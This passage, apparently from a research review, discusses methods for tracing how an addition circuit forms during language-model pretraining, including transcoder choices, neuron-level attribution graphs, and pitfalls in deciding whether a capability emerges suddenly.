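A study that follows an addition circuit through training should therefore run the search several times at each checkpoint, with fresh samples of sums in the same format. The overlap between searches at the same checkpoint is the most one can expect between searches at different checkpoints. If the overlap within each checkpoint is 0.7, an overlap of 0.68 between them is not good evidence of change. If the overlap between them is only 0.3, the edges have probably changed, and the transfer test can show whether the function has changed too. Makou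 and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most of the searches, which removes many of the borderline ones.

The comparison should use the same sums and the same corrupted versions at both checkpoints, and both checkpoints should be able to solve the sums. When a model gets only 2% of sums right, some of those may be lucky guesses, so it is safer to require that the right answer's logit be clearly higher than the others. The resulting set will contain mostly sums that the model learned first. Testing a second set, made up of sums that only the later checkpoint can solve, can then show whether the circuit for the easy sums also handles the harder ones.

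Each circuit also needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size, like the one Quirke and colleagues made for their small addition model. The result depends on the type of ablation. Their circuit retained 94% of the model's accuracy when they replaced the other components' outputs with averages, but 62% when they used values from other prompts. In a language model, the random circuits should contain the same proportion of MLPs as the circuit being tested, because MLPs are few but matter a lot. In Llama-3.2-3B, they make up about 4% of the nodes but up to 41% of a circuit.

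The cut-off for circuit size is also worth checking, because it can change the results. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 Large invented concepts and compared the shape of each concept's circuit with how well the model had learned it. Denser circuits correlated with better learning, at 0.45 when circuits had to preserve 70% of performance and 0.47 when they had to preserve 80%. For random graphs, the correlation was about zero. But the correlation between learning and how unevenly importance was spread over the nodes fell from 0.44 to 0.32 at the 80% cut-off.

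A harder test is to ablate the circuit of a different task. Across five finished models, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Most of these circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which the models seem to need for everything. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating only the components in its circuit that were not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

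Using single neurons as nodes makes the circuits much more specific, but they vary from one prompt to the next. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits made up 4% of a typical circuit. With sparse features in place of neurons, the figure was 41%.

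## Building attribution graphs at several checkpoints

Attribution graphs for 36+59 at a series of pretraining checkpoints would show how the parts of addition inside the MLPs develop, but no one appears to have published such a series for addition. The closest studies follow a different task, graph only the difference between two finished models, or cover training after pretraining.

A graph depends on the prompt and the transcoder as well as the model, so both must be comparable across checkpoints. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates how much a graph can depend on the prompt. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the smallest GPT-2 and drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". To interpret the features, it then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with other years. Earlier research had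 found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones for many starting years, but some of the transcoder's features were much narrower. One had an effect only when the last two digits of the starting year were from 06 to 14. If that range shifted to 12 to 20 at the next checkpoint, the feature would disappear from the graph for 1711, even if the model still compared years in the same way. A study of addition therefore needs to use the same large set of sums at every checkpoint.

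### Growth that comes from the transcoder

Error nodes supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so a better transcoder moves influence from error nodes to features even when the model has not changed. Long paths exaggerate the difference. Suppose the last-digit route to 95 passes through a lookup feature and a sum feature before it reaches the logit. At each of these three steps, features supply a share $r$ of the input and error nodes supply the rest. The route then carries $r^3$ of the influence on the answer:

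$$0.5^3 \approx 0.13, \qquad 0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

If the transcoder improved from 50% to 80%, the circuit would appear to grow fourfold. Conversely, a transcoder that fits later checkpoints less well, as Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder did, could make a growing circuit appear to shrink.

Giving every transcoder the same reconstruction error would not fully solve this. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues found that lower reconstruction error usually meant a higher replacement score, but the relationship differed between types of transcoder. When they fine-tuned one set of transcoders to match the model's predictions more closely, the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Researchers therefore need to report the share of influence from error nodes at every checkpoint and confirm any growth by intervening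 on the full model.

### Four designs

| Design | What stays matched | Cost | False change it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| New transcoder at each checkpoint | Text, size and training settings | A full training run per checkpoint | Features come and go with the random seed |
| One transcoder fine-tuned from checkpoint to checkpoint | Feature numbers | A shorter run per checkpoint, in sequence | A number changes meaning, or an old feature outlives its use |
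| Dictionary shared by all checkpoints | Feature numbers and activations | Activity from every checkpoint at once | Features seem active too early, or split in two |
| The model's own neurons | The physical units | No dictionary to train | A neuron changes role, or a cut-off changes the circuit's size |

Training a transcoder that covers the whole model requires the input and output of every MLP for each token. In a model with 16 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and two bytes per number, this is 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 131,000 bytes per token. This agrees with Lindsey and colleagues' figure of over 130 terabytes for one billion tokens from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Instead of storing all of this data, most researchers keep a buffer of a million or more tokens and refill it as training proceeds.

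Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens with *CLT-Forge*, a software library for this purpose. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, and required about 4 terabytes of compressed storage. Twenty checkpoints would take 2,720 GPU-hours at that rate. Building a graph is much faster, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

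Training a new transcoder at each checkpoint requires at least two seeds, because the learned features depend on the seed, and this at least doubles the training compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. When each had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and these made up 14% of all feature activations. For addition, researchers could instead match features by their operand plots, checking whether each checkpoint has any feature for "ending in 6 plus ending in 9".

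Fine-tuning one transcoder from checkpoint to checkpoint keeps the feature numbering the same. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, using small models trained on five languages. They fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, continued training its transcoder on the changed model's activity, and compared each feature's direction before and after. The directions changed most in the last layers. Training the language models and transcoders took thousands of GPU-hours in total. Some of the change in direction could come from the extra transcoder training alone. Continuing to train the transcoder on the unchanged model would measure how much.

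Fine-tuning could also cause the opposite error, in which features from an earlier checkpoint remain in the transcoder after the model has stopped using them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in one common type of transcoder, many features stay close to their random starting directions. Repeating the fine-tuning from the last checkpoint to the first would reveal features whose dates depend on the order.

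A shared dictionary is poorly suited to attribution graphs. All the checkpoints share one set of feature activations, so the final model's activity can turn on the feature "the sum ends in 5" even at step 1,000. The feature's decoder vector at that step may be close to zero, but nobody can calculate the edges into the feature from the step-1,000 model alone. With twenty checkpoints, each training token would also require about 2.6 megabytes of activations. Bayazit and colleagues found that the further apart in training the checkpoints were, the more crosscoder features never activated. The usual crosscoder artefacts, shrinkage and splitting, would also remain.

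### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

The type of transcoder matters because a cross-layer transcoder might leave out the lookup stage. One left out a stage in the toy model mentioned earlier, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

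The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining a feature's decoder vectors, so a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer ($\sqrt{4} = 2$). Four separate features would incur about four times the penalty. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers in graphs built with cross-layer transcoders, but were spread fairly evenly across layers in graphs built with ordinary transcoders.

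In the online discussion of these results, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and asked for a test. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two different ways of multiplying can agree on every input, so matching outputs don't prove that the method is the same. Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function. The reply was that this model uses two layers, and a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task. A third reader had already tried the most promising remedy, a separate penalty for each layer's decoder, on Qwen 3 and found that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

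The second reply seems right for a study of circuit formation, because the researchers want to date the intermediate stages. The evidence from real language models is weaker, since nobody knows their true circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some support, which they call preliminary. In two cross-layer transcoders, they found that features that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less. Until someone settles the question, ordinary transcoders are the safer choice for finding out when a lookup stage appeared.

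### Graphs on the model's own neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main result supports working without transcoders. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for features whose input and output directions both match those of a single neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for around half of the feature activations in late layers. For most dictionary sizes, they also made up most of the features that recurred with a new seed.

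For addition, too, most of the transcoder features in Llama-3.1-8B that wrote to the directions found by Feucht and colleagues matched neurons in their set of 28. Removing those features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. If the reliable part of a transcoder is mostly a copy of the neurons, it makes sense to use the neurons themselves, because each neuron keeps the same index across checkpoints and no transcoder has to be trained.

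However, with 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than one family of transcoders, though not lower than another. Few transcoder features in early layers match neurons. Transcoders also had features for particular two-word phrases, which almost no single neuron isolated. The combination of a 6 and a 9 is similarly specific, so a neuron graph may spread it over several units.

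Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, have come closest to following such a circuit through pretraining, but for subject–verb agreement. They compared sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. At each checkpoint, they scored every neuron $n$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v_n\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\right]$$

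Here $v_n$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They calculated the gradient with the nonlinear functions frozen, as in an attribution graph. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject it took to control at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. The set had to pass two tests, one that replaced its activations with averages and one that replaced them with its activations from the other sentence.

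The models had learned agreement by step 2,000, when the 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%, but their circuits kept changing long afterwards. In Pythia-1B, the circuit shrank from about 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 at step 50,000. These sizes are estimates, because the researchers tested only neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them. All 21 neurons were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Meanwhile, a head in layer 13 took over from two heads in layer 15 that had carried the information to the verb, and the neurons gradually switched to the new route.

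This is a good reason to use neurons as nodes, since a study of attention heads alone would have missed the continuity. But the function of the neuron at a given index can change during training. Circuit size can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In two of the 410M runs, it rebounded sharply at the same steps as spikes in the training loss.

### Comparisons after pretraining

When two models differ only slightly, researchers can graph the difference alone. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for two pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They kept the reasoning model's attention, put the base model's MLPs back, and added a small transcoder, called an adapter, at each layer:

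$$\hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell)$$

The vector $\hat{h}'_\ell$ is the stream after attention, and the adapter $T_\ell$ learns to supply what training changed in the MLP. Since the base MLP still produces most of the output, the adapters needed only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the mixed model without adapters disagreed with the reasoning model's top prediction on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters with the most active features cut this to 9.2%.

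In one example, the reasoning model had just found the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". In the attribution graph, this word depended on adapter features that promote hesitation, which in turn depended mainly on the input tokens and on features active on the prompt's formatting. The "70" had no important influence, and no adapter feature checked the answer. Hu and colleagues identified 5,623 hesitation and formatting features, 2.5% of the total. Removing them from the adapter reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the responses. Accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the other. Adding both kinds of feature to the mixed model restored the full rate of "wait", but adding either kind alone had much less effect.

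An adapter feature may represent a new computation or an old one whose output has rotated or changed in strength. The method also does not explain changes in attention. Early in pretraining, almost everything changes, so an adapter would have to reproduce most of the MLP and would lose its advantage. An adapter would work better for a short, late stage, such as the final stage of OLMo-2-1B's training, when the model improved sharply at addition.

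*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints without a transcoder. Its method takes the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a right one, then works backwards through the layers to attribute that difference to the model's internal vectors and the input tokens. The researchers collected cases where Olmo-3-7B-Think failed to follow an instruction after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, then repeated the analysis at later checkpoints. On average, the model's preference for the wrong token fell steadily, but even random changes to the model would probably have lowered this average somewhat, because every case was a failure at the first checkpoint. The influence of the input tokens shifted most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and again between 8,000 and 10,000.

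For these checkpoints, Tan and colleagues traced influence only to the input tokens and drew no graphs. They did draw graphs for Qwen3 models, using whole internal vectors as nodes, but many of the models' mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

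### A protocol for 36+59

For addition, it is best to start with graphs built from neurons and check them against a few transcoder graphs. The model also has to learn the task during the training run. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested Pythia-1.4B at six checkpoints on learning labels from examples in the prompt. The model was at chance at all six, so the experiment could not show the order in which the circuit's parts appeared. In OLMo 2 7B, copying of repeated labels came first. It was present at 42 billion tokens, and the full skill was present by 630 billion.

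Pythia-6.9B is a reasonable choice because it learns to solve most two-digit sums. Only one seed of it is available, so researchers would need a second model, such as OLMo 2 7B, to see whether the pattern repeats. A first pass could use step 0 and the steps Hong and colleagues chose for Pythia: 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. A second pass would use every checkpoint in the interval with the largest change. Hong and colleagues also provide two prompt formats, "Q: 36 + 59 =" and a question in words, "What is 36 plus 59?"

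Each sum needs altered versions that separate the two routes:

| Altered sum | What differs from 36+59 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 36+58 = 94 | Last digit, but hardly the size | Logit of 95 minus logit of 94 |
| 36+49 = 85 | Size, but not the last digit | Logit of 95 minus logit of 85 |
| 37+58 = 95 | The numbers, but not the answer | Swapping sum neurons should change little |

The same pattern applies to other sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers should select neurons on half the sums and test them on the rest, keeping pairs such as 36+59 and 59+36 in the same half. They should rank the neurons again at every checkpoint and track all those that rank highly at any checkpoint, so that they don't limit their search to neurons in the final circuit. Operand plots at each checkpoint then show whether a neuron still has the same role. Feucht and colleagues chose their cut-off for addition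 neurons by eye. This is fine for one model, but a fixed cut-off can make gradual growth look like a sudden appearance, so researchers should plot the scores themselves.

The paths to score run from the two numbers through attention heads to "=", then to neurons that combine the numbers, to neurons that write the sum, and finally to the logits. The last-digit and size routes need separate scores. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) supports this separation, as it found largely distinct groups of neurons for different digits of the answer in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For two groups $A$ and $B$ on a route, the strength of the path is

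$$P_{A \to B} = E(A) - E(A \mid B \text{ fixed})$$

$E(A)$ is how much the score falls when we give $A$ its activity from the altered sum. The second term is how much the score falls when we also hold $B$ at its original activity. If the score falls by 2.0 when $B$ can change but by only 0.5 when $B$ is fixed, then 1.5 of $A$'s effect passes through $B$.

The controls for circuit searches apply here too, with random neurons from the same layers replacing random circuits and subject–verb agreement as the other task. Researchers should also track a task that the model does well throughout the interval, such as copying a number, and check the training loss for spikes. They can also train ordinary transcoders before, during and after the apparent change, using identical settings and two seeds each, which takes six training runs instead of one or more for every checkpoint.

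| Result | What it would mean for sudden formation |
|---|---|
| Several paths on one route rise from the random level to near their final strength within a few checkpoints, with little change before or after | For, especially if both prompt formats agree |
| The paths strengthen over dozens of checkpoints while accuracy jumps | Against |
| The paths appear one after another, far apart | Against for the whole circuit, though single links may form quickly |
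| The whole rise falls between two neighbouring checkpoints | Undecided without closer checkpoints |
| Number copying changes at the same moment | Undecided, because the cause may be a general disturbance |
| Transcoder graphs grow, but the neuron paths do not | No support, because the transcoder may simply have improved |

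## Deciding whether a change is a phase change

Whether an addition circuit formed suddenly depends on what researchers measure, how often they measure it and how they plot it. The standard example of a phase change in language models comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still compare later results with this case.

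### The window in which induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues tracked in-context learning and prefix matching. In-context learning is the extent to which earlier text helps a model predict later text. They measured it as the model's average loss at the 50th token of a passage minus its average loss at the 500th. Prefix matching identifies induction heads. To measure it, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and recorded how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first.

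Both rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The in-context learning score went from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the right token is typically $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. More than 75% of the final score appeared in this window, which for large models was 1 to 2% of training. The training loss also had a small bump there, the only place where it began to fall faster again.

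Individual predictions changed as one would expect if the model had begun to copy earlier text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model got much better at completing "Durs" with "leys", a sequence that had already appeared. It got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Events that coincide may share a cause without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. To complete the second "Durs", an induction head has to find the earlier "leys", so the key at "leys" must contain information about the token before it. Normally, a head in an earlier layer puts it there, which is why one-layer models don't form induction heads. The altered models mixed each key with the previous one:

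$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learned its own value of $s$, between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had with ordinary keys.

This is good evidence that the ability to form induction heads controls when in-context learning improves. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in them and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. A constant score after the window doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same.

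### Predicting when the window opens

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the start of the rise depends on how much text the model sees at each step. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different batch sizes and context lengths, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion. They fitted each prefix-matching curve with straight segments and took the first bend as the starting point. If $B$ is the number of sequences per step and $C$ the number of tokens in each, the rise starts after about

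$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38} \text{ tokens.}$$

The predictions correlated with the observed starting points at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. This could explain why Olsson and colleagues saw the same window in models of different sizes, if those models used similar batches.

Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula gives about 0.82 billion tokens, or step 390. Xu's measurements of the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B fit this estimate. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head showed no preference for the right token. At 1.07 billion, it gave that token 3.9 times the baseline attention, and at 6.3 billion, it gave 172 times the baseline. Dating the head by when it reached 50 times the baseline would place it several billion tokens after the rise began.

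Prefix matching rose more steeply when Aoyama and colleagues selected training text with more repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens, but the rise did not start significantly earlier or later. Induction heads never formed in models trained on artificial text with few repeats. When 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one, the heads formed if the same token followed again at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. How sudden a change looks can therefore depend on the training text as well as the model. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether their formula extends to other abilities.

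### Attention sinks follow another schedule

Many heads in trained models attend mainly to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Sinks and induction heads are both often described as part of one early reorganisation of attention, but in June 2026 Xu found that they can form at very different times. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first sampled checkpoint that met each criterion:

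| Model | At least three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks | Final share of sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion | 58% |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion | 81% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion | 76% |

Xu compares the second column with the fourth and concludes that induction circuits form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in the two OLMo models. In Pythia, the checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish when the two start.

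The evidence that OLMo 1B's induction circuit formed before its sinks is convincing, but the ratio between the two token counts is imprecise. The circuit reached three heads between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and the sinks passed 50% between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26. The ratio also depends on the threshold, and for OLMoE it falls from 21 to 2 when the threshold is 10% instead of 50%.

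The share of sinks also climbed gradually in Pythia and OLMoE, but in OLMo 1B it jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in Xu's series. Xu attributes the differences between models to data and architecture, because OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B have a similar design but different training text, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE, by Xu's account, share a corpus but not a design. Each model had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could also have contributed.

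Xu's ablations show that attention patterns alone can mislead when used to date circuits. Three early induction heads in Pythia later became sinks. Removing them soon after they formed cut accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference. In OLMoE, one head's induction score fell from 156 times the baseline to the baseline itself, yet removing the head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, on a test where the full model got only 4 to 5% right. That head had begun to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is another step in the same circuit, so the drop in its induction score did not mean it had left the circuit.

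### All-or-nothing scoring

Most addition tests count an answer as right only if every digit is right. Suppose that a model writes one digit at a time and that its errors on different digits are independent. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, it gets an answer of $L$ digits right with probability $p^L$:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole three-digit answer | Whole ten-digit answer | Wrong digits per three-digit answer |
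|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

On ten-digit answers, the model seems to learn almost nothing while its per-digit accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and then seems to learn rapidly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this calculation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to dispute the claim that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on sums of two four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. A small test can hide such low accuracy. A model that gets 30% of digits right will get about 0.24% of five-digit answers right, so it will most likely get none right in a test of 100 sums. Schaeffer and colleagues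 also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the sudden abilities earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

Their argument concerns models of different sizes, but the arithmetic applies equally to checkpoints, even when the answer is a single token. If the logit of 95 rises steadily relative to that of 85, the model's answer to 36+59 changes from wrong to right when the two cross. Across many similar sums, most of the crossings could fall between two checkpoints, so accuracy would jump even though the logits changed steadily. Aoyama and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which copying accuracy rose slightly after the average rank of the right token improved. Rank can improve first because moving the right token from 50,257th place to second doesn't change accuracy.

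Critics have raised several objections. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made the original claim, had already scored three tasks with partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word puzzle, the number of wrong tokens correlated poorly with solving the puzzle and barely separated easy questions from hard ones.

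*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the reply most relevant to training because it examined checkpoints. On two collections of multiple-choice questions, it measured the probability the model gave the right option and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a perfect prediction. Both stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

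So all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump, but a continuous score such as probability can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer rise at a constant rate from −6 to 6. The probability then rises from 0.12 to 0.88 in the middle third of that time, about three quarters of its total increase. Researchers should therefore plot the logit difference as well as the probability. If the logit difference also stays flat and then rises steeply, scoring is unlikely to explain the jump.

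### Sparse checkpoints and logarithmic axes

The jump in OLMo 1B's attention sinks covers 147 billion tokens, about half the length of Pythia's entire training. It looks vertical because Xu sampled only ten checkpoints. The jump spans 70,000 steps, and OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, according to Aoyama and colleagues, so checkpoints that would show its shape should exist.

Summary statistics don't remove this dependence on spacing. For a rising curve with values $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score from earlier work that divides the total rise by the size of a typical step:

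$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0 to 100% in ten equal steps, the score is 10. If nine of the steps are 1 point each and the other is 91 points, the score is 100. But a steady rise sampled in 100 equal steps also scores 100, so the score is only meaningful when compared with that of a straight line at the same checkpoints. The score also becomes infinite if the curve is flat most of the time.

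The horizontal axis can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in tokens takes up the same width. A skill that improves at a constant rate over 300 billion tokens is 1% complete after 3 billion and 10% complete after 30 billion, so 90% of the improvement falls in the last tenfold stretch and the curve seems to rise suddenly. A linear axis can make early changes look sudden too. On a linear plot of Pythia's training, a slow improvement between steps 100 and 1,000 takes up 0.6% of the width and looks like a vertical line.

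Plotting an ability against the pretraining loss raises the same difficulty. Late in training, a small drop in loss can take very many tokens, so a slow improvement can look abrupt.

The induction window is narrow on both a logarithmic and a linear axis. It spans one doubling of the training tokens, out of about 17 between Pythia's first step and its last, and less than 1% of Pythia's training run. The case for calling an addition circuit's formation a phase change would be similarly strong if the circuit's rise were steep on both axes.

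### Averages over questions and seeds

An average score can stay flat while scores on different groups of questions change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling* describes tasks where, over some range of model sizes, larger models do worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. The two trends cancel out at first. When scores on the easy questions start to improve again, the average rises sharply, although neither group's score improves as suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns about mixing easy and hard subsets. For addition tasks, sums with and without a carry are an obvious pair to separate.

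Averaging can also hide real jumps. If the model in each of eight training runs abruptly learns to carry, but at a different step, the mean across runs rises in eight increments of 12.5 percentage points. The training loss can hide jumps too, because it averages over thousands of skills. Barez and colleagues discuss a model in which each skill appears suddenly but the total loss falls smoothly, because some skills are needed much more often than others.

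In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied differences between seeds. They trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the most common result jumped, while the mean and the share of successful runs changed gradually.

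Suppose, for example, that at one model size 45% of the runs reach an accuracy of 90% and the rest stay at zero, and that at the next size 55% succeed. The most common result jumps from zero to 90%, but the mean rises only from about 40% to 50%. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily see accuracy jump from zero to 90%, even though the chance of success had risen by only 10 percentage points.

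The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The difference between a run that had learned the skill and one that hadn't was therefore not an artefact of scoring. But the size at which a single series of models jumps depends partly on luck. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the team varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

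These results compare finished models, while a checkpoint series follows one run. For training, it therefore makes sense to plot each seed separately. Researchers who want an average can first line up the curves at the step where each seed reaches half its final value, so that differences in timing don't make the rise look more gradual.

### Progress behind a flat loss

A model can change internally while its loss stays flat, so it is also a mistake to infer from a flat loss that nothing is happening. Grokking is the best-known example, but it involves a model that first memorises a fixed set of examples. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports hidden progress in small transformers that received new examples at every step and so had no fixed set to memorise.

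Their main task was to add each number in a list to the one before it, modulo 17. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. To see what happened in between, Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the right positions:

$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from output position $i$ to position $j$, and $\Omega$ contains the pairs that the task requires. If the model gives weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to the two numbers it has to add, and a total of 0.7 to everything else, its attention progress is 0.3. Attention progress rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

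They also tested whether attention was delaying the rest of the model. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 during training shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave a new model the attention weights and embeddings of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the trained MLP did not help. So in this small model, the slow part was learning which positions to attend to.

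They observed the same pattern when the task was to add two numbers of up to four digits. The model wrote its answer from right to left, and during the plateau it learned only the last digit it wrote, which is 1 if the total reaches 10,000 and 0 otherwise. This digit is relatively easy because, with random four-digit numbers, a model that used only the two thousands digits would get it right about 95% of the time, guessing only when they add up to 9. Exact-match accuracy would not reflect this partial solution, but accuracy for each digit would, and the attention measure would show progress towards the rest.

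During the plateau, the models also tended to repeat the same output token, and their internal vectors at different output positions became almost parallel. Gopalani and Hu found the same early in the training of real language models. In OLMo 2 7B, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. In several Pythia models, it rose above 0.9 within the first few training steps. The earliest checkpoints are therefore in an unusual state, though this doesn't show that an addition circuit in a language model also forms only after attention has developed.

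Xu reports an internal change that came before induction. Xu calculated each head's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the head's output varies. In the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, before the head had any preference for the right token. But other kinds of head also had high ratios, so a high ratio is not enough to predict what a head will become.

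A sudden change in behaviour can also come from parts that change slowly. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' combined contributions changed the model's performance sharply, even though no single head changed sharply. In such a case, it would be a mistake to look for one component that formed at the moment of the jump.

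### How the loss responds to small changes in the weights

Unlike all these measures, the local learning coefficient (LLC) does not require researchers to know what they are looking for. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. The LLC measures how much the weights can vary before the loss gets worse.

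Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. For small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

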